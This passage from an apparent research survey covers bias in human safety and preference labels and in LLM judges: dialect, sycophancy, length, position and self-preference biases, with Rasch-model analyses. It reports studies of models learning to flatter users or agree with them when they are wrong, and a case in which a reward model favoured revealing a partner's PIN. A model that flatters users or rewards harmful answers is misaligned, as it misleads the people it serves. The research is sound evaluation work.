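The researchers measured both abilities on a scale from 0 to 4 in two public datasets. One contains ratings of AI-generated images by people from 30 combinations of ethnicity, age and gender, along with safe-or-unsafe verdicts from experts who followed written guidelines. The other contains toxicity ratings of 107,620 comments.

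Latinx and East Asian groups were the weakest at ordering images by severity, as judged against experts' verdicts, but they told safe from unsafe images about as well as the other groups. Among East Asian raters as a whole, the share of images that experts called unsafe did not rise consistently as the group's most common score went from 1 to 3. Raising a threshold on this group's scores from 1 to 3 would not reliably select images that experts consider worse. A model trained on everyone's scores together would learn from 3s that do not all mean the same thing.

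Common rank statistics, such as Kendall's tau, did not reveal this because they closely tracked the ability to tell levels apart but not the ability to order them by severity.

The results also depend on the reference. When the researchers replaced the experts' verdicts with the judgment of the other crowd raters, Black groups scored lowest on both measures, which they had not done against the experts. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may have covered harms to historically marginalised groups that the crowd's collective judgment missed. In the comment data, LGBTQ+ groups and groups for whom religion was important matched the crowd's ordering less well. A low score on these measures shows that a group's ratings differ from the reference, but not whether carelessness or something else caused the difference.

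### The reasons that labels leave out

A severity score also omits the rater's reasons. In *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz et al., AIES 2025), 637 people rated 1,000 AI-generated images and left 5,372 optional comments explaining their ratings.

Many comments concerned things the safety categories did not cover. Some raters saw a distorted face as a sign of pain, or as disturbing in itself, where a developer would see a technical fault. Some judged the prompt as well as the image, although they were instructed to prioritise the image. Raters sometimes focused so much on nudity that they overlooked stereotypes or violence in the same image. A model trained only on the scores could learn that distorted faces are unsafe, and nobody could tell why from the scores alone.

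The gap between groups also depended on the wording of the question. When asked how harmful an image was to them personally, Black participants gave a mean score of 1.09 and White participants 0.70. When asked how harmful others would find it, they gave 1.23 and 1.04, which is about half the gap. Women also scored images higher than men did, even after the researchers removed the sexual and gender-related images.

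Wang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to identify moral reasoning in the comments, such as concern for others' welfare, fairness or purity. It found some moral sentiment in 24.4% of comments, and those about care, equality or purity tended to have higher harm scores. The count is uncertain because, on Reddit posts that trained people had labelled, GPT-4o found only 42% of the posts expressing care and 20% of those expressing purity, and most of its purity labels were wrong. The comments themselves are firmer evidence than the percentages, though a third of participants left none.

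### What would show inheritance

A model that shares a bias with human raters may have learned it from their labels or in pretraining, when it learned to predict large amounts of text. To show that the bias came from the labels, researchers need to find it in the labels that trained that particular model and confirm that changing those labels changes the model's bias.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, gave ten reward models questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference remained when the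 preference data and training procedure were identical, so the human labels cannot explain it. The researchers also found it in the pretrained models. One-word answers are far from normal use, so the study doesn't show how much such differences affect scores for full replies.

### Dialect in toxicity labels

In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues studied widely used hate-speech datasets. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), they found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels, and that models trained on the data repeated the pattern. Tweets in the dialect were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found a bias against the dialect in all five. In 2022, Sap and colleagues reported that people who scored higher on a scale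 of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

The 2019 work supports the idea that models inherit bias from human ratings, because it found the bias both in the labels and in the models trained on them. More recent work on reward models does not link the models' bias to their labels. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, took 1,843 pairs of answers with a known preferred answer and used rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. All 17 reward models tested then picked the preferred answer less often, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, a model favoured refusing a request for a partner's phone PIN in standard English but favoured revealing the PIN when the request was in African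 American English.

All 17 models also gave lower rewards to the answers translated into African American English, but part of that penalty may be for awkward text, because speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of such translations at only 3 out of 5. On texts written by people, 11 of the 17 models scored the African American English version higher than the standard English one. The researchers had to score these texts without a prompt, which may have affected the result. Mire and colleagues did not check the models' training labels for the same bias.

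In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) found a similarly mixed pattern. Reward models scored isolated words found only in African American English higher than those found only in standard English. In full reasoning problems, they penalised the dialect by amounts that varied with the task and the model. A uniform prejudice copied from human raters would not produce this pattern. Elle also measured how each text would change a model's parameters during pretraining. The same problem written in two dialects produced changes that were less alike than those from two unrelated texts in standard English, so some of the difference may arise before anyone collects preferences.

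### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for its source in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published set of human preferences. They found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts. Both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one.

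But agreement is often the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated users' valid claims from invalid ones. They used an LLM rater to place answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, then compared the answers people chose with those they rejected. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The table gives this gap for both kinds of claim in three datasets.

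| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, most of the preference for agreement seems reasonable. Chatbot Arena voters show a harmful preference, since they favoured agreement most when a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In such cases, the paid raters from five countries who produced the Community Alignment data slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. The bias thus depends on who the raters are and what task they are given. These figures also depend on the LLM rater, which matched the researchers' majority label on 92% of 299 test items.

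Even accurate labels could produce a sycophantic rater. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will rightly prefer answers that agree with those users. A reward model may then learn to reward agreement in general, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature, such as flattery, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and they chose the flattering version about half the time. On the same pairs, three general-purpose models prompted as raters, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. The training data for these three models is not public. Four reward models trained on preference data chose the flattering version no more often than people did.

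Evidence from chat models also weakens the case that models simply inherit what human ratings contain. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from general text and example conversations, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. But this is an imperfect test of human labels, because GPT-4-class models supplied the preferences for one of the three models, Tülu 3.

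### Length and style

People also tend to choose longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a positive correlation between length and preference in HH-RLHF, and evidence that controlling for length substantially changes model rankings based on crowdsourced votes. Some of this preference is justified. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) observes that a thorough explanation with evidence is usually longer than a vague one, and that some users ask for detail. In one experiment described in *Reward Bias Substitution*, two methods of making reward models less sensitive to length lowered the models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

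The best evidence on inheritance comes from comparing a model's preferences with those in its own training labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the dataset used to train their four reward models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, it was labelled the better answer 65.5% of the time. The reward models also preferred structured answers, and so did a new group of people who judged the rewritten pairs, at about the same rate.

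For technical jargon, the labels favoured the answer with more jargon only slightly, 54.4% of the time. Yet on the rewritten pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Across all five features tested, the average correlation between a feature and preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The models apparently turned weak patterns in the labels into strong preferences. The study treats the Skywork labels as human, but Skywork combines several datasets, so some of its labels may come from models.

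*WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models trained on increasing amounts of data, suggests that models rely on length as a shortcut until they learn better reasons for people's choices. Its models quickly learned the pairs in which people had chosen the longer answer, which were the majority, and learned the others only gradually. Their predictions correlated with style more strongly than the human labels did, but this correlation tended to fall with more data and larger models.

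Bharadwaj and colleagues also added training pairs that ranked the preferred answer above a version of the rejected answer with an exaggerated feature, then trained the reward models further. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose slightly for structure and flattery, which the models had not favoured more than people did. This shows that training labels can change these preferences, but not that the original labels created them, since new examples can also override a tendency from pretraining. The case for inheritance is still stronger here than in the recent work on dialect or flattery.

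### Disagreement and the choice of a standard

Most datasets reduce several people's ratings to one label, usually by majority vote. Suppose three of ten raters find a reply unsafe, and all three belong to the group it describes. The majority label is "safe", the same as for a reply that nobody objected to. These labels don't give a model trained on them any basis for scoring the two replies differently.

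Keeping the individual ratings would preserve the difference, and it can also change which rater a team picks. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) considers items that have more than one correct rating, either because the criteria are ambiguous or because people disagree on principle. The model raters that performed best when people had to choose a single label could be among the worst when the evaluation allowed several correct ones. Forcing a single choice hides differences in how people and models resolve ambiguous cases.

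One argument for a single agreed standard is that a filter must either block a reply or let it through, and a written policy makes that decision consistent and lets outsiders dispute it. A policy can also protect a minority better than a vote, as the experts' guidelines may have done for Black raters in the image data. Some disagreement deserves no weight. For example, averaging in the ratings of people who flag a dialect because of racist beliefs would spread their prejudice. Collecting ratings from many social groups is also often more expensive than having trained raters apply guidelines.

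But a guideline reflects the views of whoever wrote it, and people who all follow it will agree with one another even where it is wrong. Latinx and East Asian raters ordered the images differently from the experts, and the experts' high agreement with one another could not show which ordering was better. Mishra and colleagues suggest that developers who train on guidelines measure where each group departs from them, then choose training items of varying severity using the scores of the most responsive raters in every group. They recommend that developers who train on the crowd's ratings inspect the items on which a group departs from the crowd, to see whether it has a distinct view of safety. If the raters misunderstood the question, clearer instructions may solve the problem. If they understood it and still disagree about what counts as harm, more labels will not resolve the disagreement,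 and the developer has to choose a standard and say whose judgment it follows.

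## Human and model raters scoring the same material

Several research groups have had people and language models rate the same texts using the same questions. An agreement rate summarizes the results poorly because it doesn't show the source of the disagreement. A model might be stricter than people on every question, which is easy to correct, or it might agree with them on most questions but disagree on the most serious one.

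### Separating the text from the rater

Exam boards have long had to compare marks from examiners who are not equally strict. One of their tools is the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that estimates the quality of the work, the difficulty of the task and the strictness of the examiner separately. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to hate speech. People and language models answered ten questions about each of many social media comments, such as whether the comment was insulting or called for violence. Most questions had five ordered answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The Rasch model predicts how likely a rater is to choose category k rather than the category just below it:

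log(p_k / p_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, and δ is the difficulty of the question, which is high if only very hateful comments get a "yes". The rater's threshold is α, and τ_k is the step up to category k. Sachdeva and Boudol call α "severity", although a rater with a higher α flags less.

Suppose a comment has θ = 1, the question has δ = 0.5, and the step from "neither" to "agree" is 0.5. For a rater with a threshold of 0, the right-hand side is 0, so "agree" and "neither" are equally likely. For a rater with a threshold of −1, it is 1, so "agree" is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as "neither". If the first rater reads a more hateful comment, with θ = 2, the odds are also 2.7, so the first rater would tend to give this comment the same answer that the second rater gives the milder one. If the raters rate some of the same comments, the Rasch model can estimate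 the difference between their thresholds and adjust for it.

The equation assumes that a rater's threshold is the same for every comment and question. When ratings don't fit this assumption, researchers can add a term to find which ones cause the mismatch.

### Hate speech on a human scale and a model scale

The human ratings came from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, for which 11,143 people rated 50,070 comments. Nine main models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, rated 5,990 of these comments. A wider set of 33 models rated only 70 comments, each with more than 200 human ratings.

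Sachdeva and Boudol first fitted the equation to the nine models' ratings alone. The resulting scale ordered the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further above the milder questions than on the human scale, so a comment had to be more extreme before the models answered "yes" to them. For example, about 88% of both people and models said a comment about violent acts against disabled people was violent, but 75% of people and 11% of the models said it called for mass killing. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models apply the most serious questions more literally than people do.

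They then placed the models on the human scale by fixing θ and δ at the values estimated from people. All nine models had lower thresholds than the median human rater, so they flagged more readily overall. GPT-5.4 was closest to the median, at −0.18, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest, at −1.27. This gap made Llama's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring categories about three times GPT-5.4's.

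A single threshold per model hid differences between the questions. When the researchers allowed a separate adjustment for each combination of model and question, 30 of the 90 adjustments were statistically significant. All nine models were more likely to label a comment hate speech than their overall thresholds predicted, and they were generally less likely than predicted to flag comments on the three most serious questions. A developer who noticed only that a model applied the hate speech label too often, and raised its threshold on every question, could cause it to miss more calls for violence.

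The models also used the answer categories inconsistently. Each step up the scale, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree", should require a more hateful comment than the step before. On the three most serious questions, the models' steps followed no consistent order. When two neighbouring steps are reversed, the category between them is not the most likely answer for any comment, so the scale has fewer working categories than it appears to. Human raters had similar trouble with these questions, and the human scale reduces them to two answer categories.

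Raters can agree closely even when they all avoid the same category. On the violence question, Krippendorff's alpha among the models was 0.758. Agreement among models is also weak evidence that they match people. On whether a comment was hate speech, alpha was 0.861 among the models and 0.662 among people, but the models agreed with the median human answer less on this question than on any of the other nine.

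Across the wider set, more capable models tended to have higher thresholds, closer to people's. The correlation with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability, was 0.52. Capability may not be the cause, since newer models also differ in how their developers trained them to handle sensitive text.

Thresholds also depended on the prompt. When the researchers reversed the questions so that genocide came first, most of the nine models became more reluctant to flag. The change was significant for the four least capable models. GPT-OSS 120B changed the most, with its odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring categories falling by nearly half.

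The group a comment targeted also mattered, and 82 of the 126 adjustments for particular groups were statistically significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the human scale predicted, and they were generally more reluctant than predicted to flag comments about gay people. The more capable models were also generally more reluctant than predicted to flag comments about Black people, while the less capable ones were more willing. Because the predictions come from human ratings, each difference could reflect a bias in the models, in the human raters or in both.

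### Which cases are hard to rate

A team with a limited budget might want people to check only the difficult cases. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested whether the same cases are difficult for people and models. They had 17 open models rate 1,600 news summaries that eight people had already rated on four qualities. They then fitted a Rasch model to each group's ratings and measured how far each summary's ratings fell from the predicted ones. A large gap means the group rated the summary erratically, even after allowing for the summary's quality and each rater's threshold.

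The two groups' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.371, but the correlation between their gaps was only 0.089. When the comparison was restricted to three human experts and the seven largest models, the correlation for quality rose to 0.688, while the correlation for gaps was still only 0.092. The models were more erratic than people when rating a summary's factual consistency with its article, but less erratic when rating its coherence. Disagreement among human raters is therefore a poor guide to where these models need checking. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that many developers use as raters.

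### The choice of rating scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the scales differed only in numerical range.

The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares the variation between items with the variation between raters. It equals 1 only when the raters give identical scores. If one rater always scores a point lower than another, their ordinary correlation is still 1, but the ICC falls. The table gives the ICC between the average human score and the average model score.

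| Benchmark | What raters scored | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice | Moral decisions | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity of a text | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | Quality of a summary | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of an answer | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
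| MT-Bench | Quality of a chatbot's answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale gave the closest match between model and human scores overall and on four of the six benchmarks. Its lead over 0–100 was small, and with only 25 items per benchmark, the best scale for any one task is uncertain. The type of task mattered much more than the scale. Model scores were close to human scores on toxicity and sentence similarity, but not on the open-ended answers that developers most often need a rater for.

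MT-Bench had the lowest ICC on the 0–5 scale but also the smallest average gap between human and model scores, at 8.5% of the scale. This can happen when most answers get similar scores, because even small errors are then large compared with the differences between answers. A rater can therefore score each answer almost correctly and still be poor at telling them apart.

Changing the scale also changed the models' own judgments, so halving a model's score out of ten does not reliably give the score it would have given out of five. On ToxiGen, the models' scores nearly matched across the three scales once converted to the same range, with an average ICC of 0.949. Agreement was lower on MT-Bench, where the average was 0.740 and the smallest model, Mistral 7B, had an ICC of 0.479.

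### Clinicians and models in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) compared six Rwandan clinicians with five model raters. The 524 query-response pairs, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda, came from an earlier benchmarking study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. In that study, local clinicians and five language models answered questions from community health workers.

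Two clinicians scored each response from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information and likelihood of harm. They worked independently, then discussed any scores more than a point apart, with a third clinician supervising. The researchers dropped 18 pairs on which the clinicians could not resolve their disagreements. The models received the same criteria and four examples of human scoring.

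A model counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on four of the 11 criteria, Google's medical model MedGemma on three, and every other model on two or fewer. GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight criteria and Gemini 2.5 Pro was more lenient on eight, so the same chatbot could look dangerous or safe depending on which of these two models rated it.

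Combining the models' scores helped only a little. A simple average of the five models matched the clinicians on one criterion. A weighted average of three models matched them on five, but the researchers chose the weights to fit the human scores, so that average may do worse on new material.

The models differed most strikingly from the clinicians on demographic bias, a criterion that covers unfair treatment by age, gender, ethnicity or wealth. The models gave virtually every response a perfect score, while the clinicians marked some down. Weighting the models' scores differently can't fix this, because any weighted average of perfect scores is also perfect. A developer who relied on these models would report that every chatbot in the test was free of demographic bias, and would have no way to rank them on it.

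The models agreed with one another more than with the clinicians. The average weighted kappa was 0.53 between two models, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a model and a clinician. But the clinicians as a group were slightly more consistent than the models by Krippendorff's alpha (0.55 against 0.50).

Cost is the strongest argument for using the models anyway. Claude, the most expensive model, cost $0.122 per response in Kinyarwanda, while a clinician cost $9.17, about 75 times as much. A health service could afford to have a model check every answer its chatbot gives, and could pay clinicians to rate the criteria on which the models are unreliable.

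Other medical comparisons found closer agreement. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with the physicians' reference labels 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. Williams and colleagues also cite HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, where GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria. HealthBench graders check whether an answer meets specific requirements written for that case, such as naming the right dose. These checks leave less to interpretation than a five-point score for "logical reasoning". That may explain much of the difference, although the studies also used different questions, models and clinicians.

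### When a fixed correction is enough

If a model always scores half a point too low, a developer can add half a point to each score. Like the formal correction of pass rates, this works only if the error stays the same on new material.

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on a 1,000-point scale. Their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average, a difference that correlation does not measure. A simple adjustment to a sample of human-marked essays removed each model's average error, and 30 to 100 essays gave most of the benefit. In the worst case, the adjustment reduced the share of essays wrongly failed at a pass mark from 56% to 10%.

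The adjustment did not remove disagreement about particular essays. If a model marks one essay 100 points too high and another 100 points too low, its average error is zero, but both students still get the wrong mark. Having the same model mark each essay several times made the marks more stable but not more accurate.

The adjustment also stops being valid when the model changes. Average marks shifted in all five comparisons between an older model and its successor, by as much as 133 points. A school that switched versions between two year groups could record a large decline even if the writing was no worse. Sunkavalli found that re-marking a fixed set of 20 essays would detect four of the five shifts.

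*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) shows how a correction to model scores can fail within a single project. People, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored 242 customer-service calls handled by automated voice agents for a retailer and a telecoms company. The agents ran in three configurations, which differed in what they knew about the customer. For each metric, the researchers divided the average human score by the average model score. Multiplying a model's scores by this ratio would make their average match the human average.

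For one metric, how often customers had to repeat or correct themselves, the models' figures were about double the human ones. The ratio of human to model figures stayed between 0.44 and 0.56 for both models, both companies and all three configurations, so halving the models' figures would have brought every average within about 14% of the human figure. The three human raters also gave similar scores, so there was a consistent human figure to correct toward.

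Safety scores were much less stable. One metric was the share of irreversible actions, such as cancellations, that the agent carried out only after the customer explicitly confirmed them. In the telecoms calls, people put this share at 99% and GPT-4.1 put it at 20%. The people were more lenient, because the study defines a higher score as safer behaviour, although Singh and colleagues describe them as stricter on safety. The ratio of the human score to GPT-4.1's was 5.5 in the first configuration and 4.0 in the third. Applying the first ratio to the third configuration would give an impossible corrected share of 136%. In the retail calls, the ratio was never above 1.5.

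Sometimes the human raters disagreed with each other. In one telecoms configuration, the three raters estimated that an agent needed an average of 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns to recover from an error. A correction fitted to the highest estimate would be almost four times as large as one fitted to the lowest. Singh and colleagues recommend giving human raters clearer instructions in such cases.

They consider a separate correction for each metric well supported for the retail calls, where human and model scores had correlations above 0.9, and less well supported for the telecoms calls, where the correlations were 0.30 and 0.59. These correlations were calculated across the average scores for ten metrics, not across individual conversations. One metric, the number of recovery turns, has much larger values than the others and raises the correlation. Without it, the retail correlations calculated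 from the published averages are only 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.76 for GPT-5. Even a perfect correlation across metrics would not show that the correction for any one metric holds in new conversations.

A fixed correction can therefore be good enough for reporting an average, if human raters agree on the target and the ratio has held in settings like the new one. A change of language may be enough to make the correction inaccurate. When Williams and colleagues moved from English to Kinyarwanda, the gap between MedGemma's scores and the clinicians' grew by 0.24 points, more than their entire equivalence margin.

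### When people and models disagree

None of these comparisons can show whether people or models are right when their ratings differ. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed each comment's hatefulness at the value derived from human ratings, so every difference appeared as a property of the models. If they had used the models' values instead, the same ratings would have made people look too reluctant to call comments hate speech.

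The Rwandan clinicians may have recognised demographic bias that only someone who works there would notice, or they may have marked down harmless answers. They also gave higher scores to answers by fellow clinicians (odds ratio 2.65). Those answers may have been better, or the clinicians may have preferred a familiar style. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a model could differ from clinicians because it is closer to the correct answer, and that they cannot test this without a definition of "correct".

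Some disagreements between raters can be settled by checking the material. A careful reader of the transcript could tell whether a customer confirmed a cancellation, which would settle most of the gap between 99% and 20%. Other disagreements depend on what the question means. The designers of a question about calls for mass killing have to decide how literally they mean it before raters can say whether a comment about violence against disabled people qualifies. Researchers can also find some errors without knowing the right score, as Törnberg did by changing only a message's dialect. Similarly, if a model prefers answer A when it comes first and answer B when the order is reversed, at least one of those judgments is wrong, regardless of which answer people would choose.

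## Experiments on order, length and authorship

Researchers can test for order bias by swapping two answers and counting how often the verdict changes. They test for other biases the same way, by changing one feature of a comparison while keeping quality fixed. Order is the easiest feature to change on its own. Length is harder because extra words usually add content. Authorship is harder still because different models rarely write the same text, so researchers have to find different answers of equal quality.

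A rater that never changed its verdict would pass all of these tests. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore added edits that should change the verdict. Seven raters judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only a claim's style, while others changed its meaning, for example by removing a "may". Human annotators decided which way the meaning had moved. At cut-offs where the raters kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits to meaning.

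### Order

Suppose a rater compares 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders. In 70 pairs it picks the same answer both times. In 24 it picks whichever answer comes first, and in 6 whichever comes second. Swapping the answers therefore reverses its preference in 30 pairs, a flip rate of 30%. The rater picks the first answer in 70 + 48 = 118 of the 200 comparisons, or 59%, so its position bias (the distance from an even split) is nine percentage points. If it had favored the first position in 15 of those 30 pairs and the second in the other 15, the position bias would be zero, but the flip rate would still be 30%.

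For *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 raters in March and April 2026. On 2,391 MT-Bench pairs, position bias ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Newer and larger raters were usually less biased, but GPT-5.4 still had a bias of 8.3 points. The median flip rate among 16 of the raters was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench. The researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so these figures may not hold for raters that reason before they answer.

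Running the rater again with the same order does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias but also a test–retest reliability of 0.992, because it favoured the same position every time.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five raters. It showed each rater 50 pairs of identical answers, for which the right verdict is a tie. This test is easy because a rater can notice that the texts match. The same raters sometimes reversed their verdicts when the answers differed.

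The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, keep the verdict if the two runs agree, and otherwise record a tie. Soumik tried this on 400 MT-Bench pairs and on 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference label.

| Rater | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
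|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 73.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 80.0 | 78.5 |

The remedy cancels a preference for one position but does not identify which answer is better. On MT-Bench, where people also recorded ties, agreement rose slightly, but the gain was statistically significant only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On LLMBar a tie is always wrong, so the remedy turned some correct verdicts into errors. A team that needs only an average win rate can randomise the order instead. This balances the advantage between the models without requiring extra judgements, although order still affects individual verdicts.

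### Length

Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 raters. This suggests that length hardly affects verdicts any more, although they used ordinary MT-Bench answers without matching them for quality. A correlation near zero can also occur when a rater prefers longer answers in some pairs and shorter ones in others. Norman and colleagues warn that their result comes from a single rubric.

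Soumik's test comes closer to isolating the effect of length. He paired 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that elaborated without adding facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A rater that chose the longer answer 72% of the time and the shorter one 28% would score +0.44.

| Rater | Length bias score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
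| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Claude appeared to prefer shorter answers, but with only 50 pairs this could be chance. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, and all five raters chose the full version at least 88% of the time. Llama and the Gemini models thus favoured padding, but they also usually rejected answers with missing content.

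Other studies also find differences between raters. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless filler to answers, and the bias score was 0.547 for a very small Qwen model and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four raters but none in the fourth, Skywork. The direction of the bias depends on the rater and on what the extra words contain. It is less clear whether the direction also changes between tasks, such as marking essays and checking medical advice.

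Controlling for length can create a new bias. RewardBench, a benchmark for raters, was designed to keep correct answers from being longer than incorrect ones. Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of its pairs, so a preference for short answers would raise a rater's score. Changing the rater's prompt is not a dependable alternative. Soumik compared nine strategies, including detailed rubrics and step-by-step reasoning, and found none that consistently reduced length bias across all the raters.

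### A model's own answers

A model that rates its own answer above another model's may be biased, or it may have written the better answer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate these two explanations in four steps.

1. Twenty models each answered 100 questions.
2. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten. Two answers to the same question counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.
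3. Each of the 20 models compared its own answers with equally good ones from the others, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times.
4. Each model also compared pairs of equally good answers by other models. The researchers named one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often the model chose it both times.

The self-preference score is the rate in step 3 minus the rate in step 4. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time and the target 43.4%, for a score of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19.3% of the time and the target 42.2%, for a score of −22.9 points. In all, eight models favoured their own text, nine favoured other models' text, and three showed no significant preference.

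Yang and colleagues say that subtracting the baseline also removes general preferences for a style or length, but it corrects for sensitivity to order, not for those preferences. The target can be either answer in a pair, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the rater gives the same verdict in both orders. A model that writes long answers and rates long answers higher would still get a positive score, even if it had no special preference for its own text.

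The scores also depend on GPT-5 and Gemini being right about which answers are equally good. If both overrated Claude's answers, Claude would be correct to choose the alternatives. Three human experts checked 1,000 answers, mostly close cases, and agreed with the automatic sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time.

Models that could reliably pick the better answer still often favoured text by authorship. In pairs with a large quality gap, 13 of the 20 models chose the better answer at least 80% of the time. Six of these 13 favoured their own text by more than eight points, four favoured other models' text by more than eight, and three were close to neutral. LongCat chose the better answer most often, in 87% of pairs, and had the strongest self-preference. However, all 13 models scored between 81% and 87% on only 100 pairs each, and chance could produce differences of that size.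 The study therefore can't show whether self-preference rises or falls with capability among competent raters.

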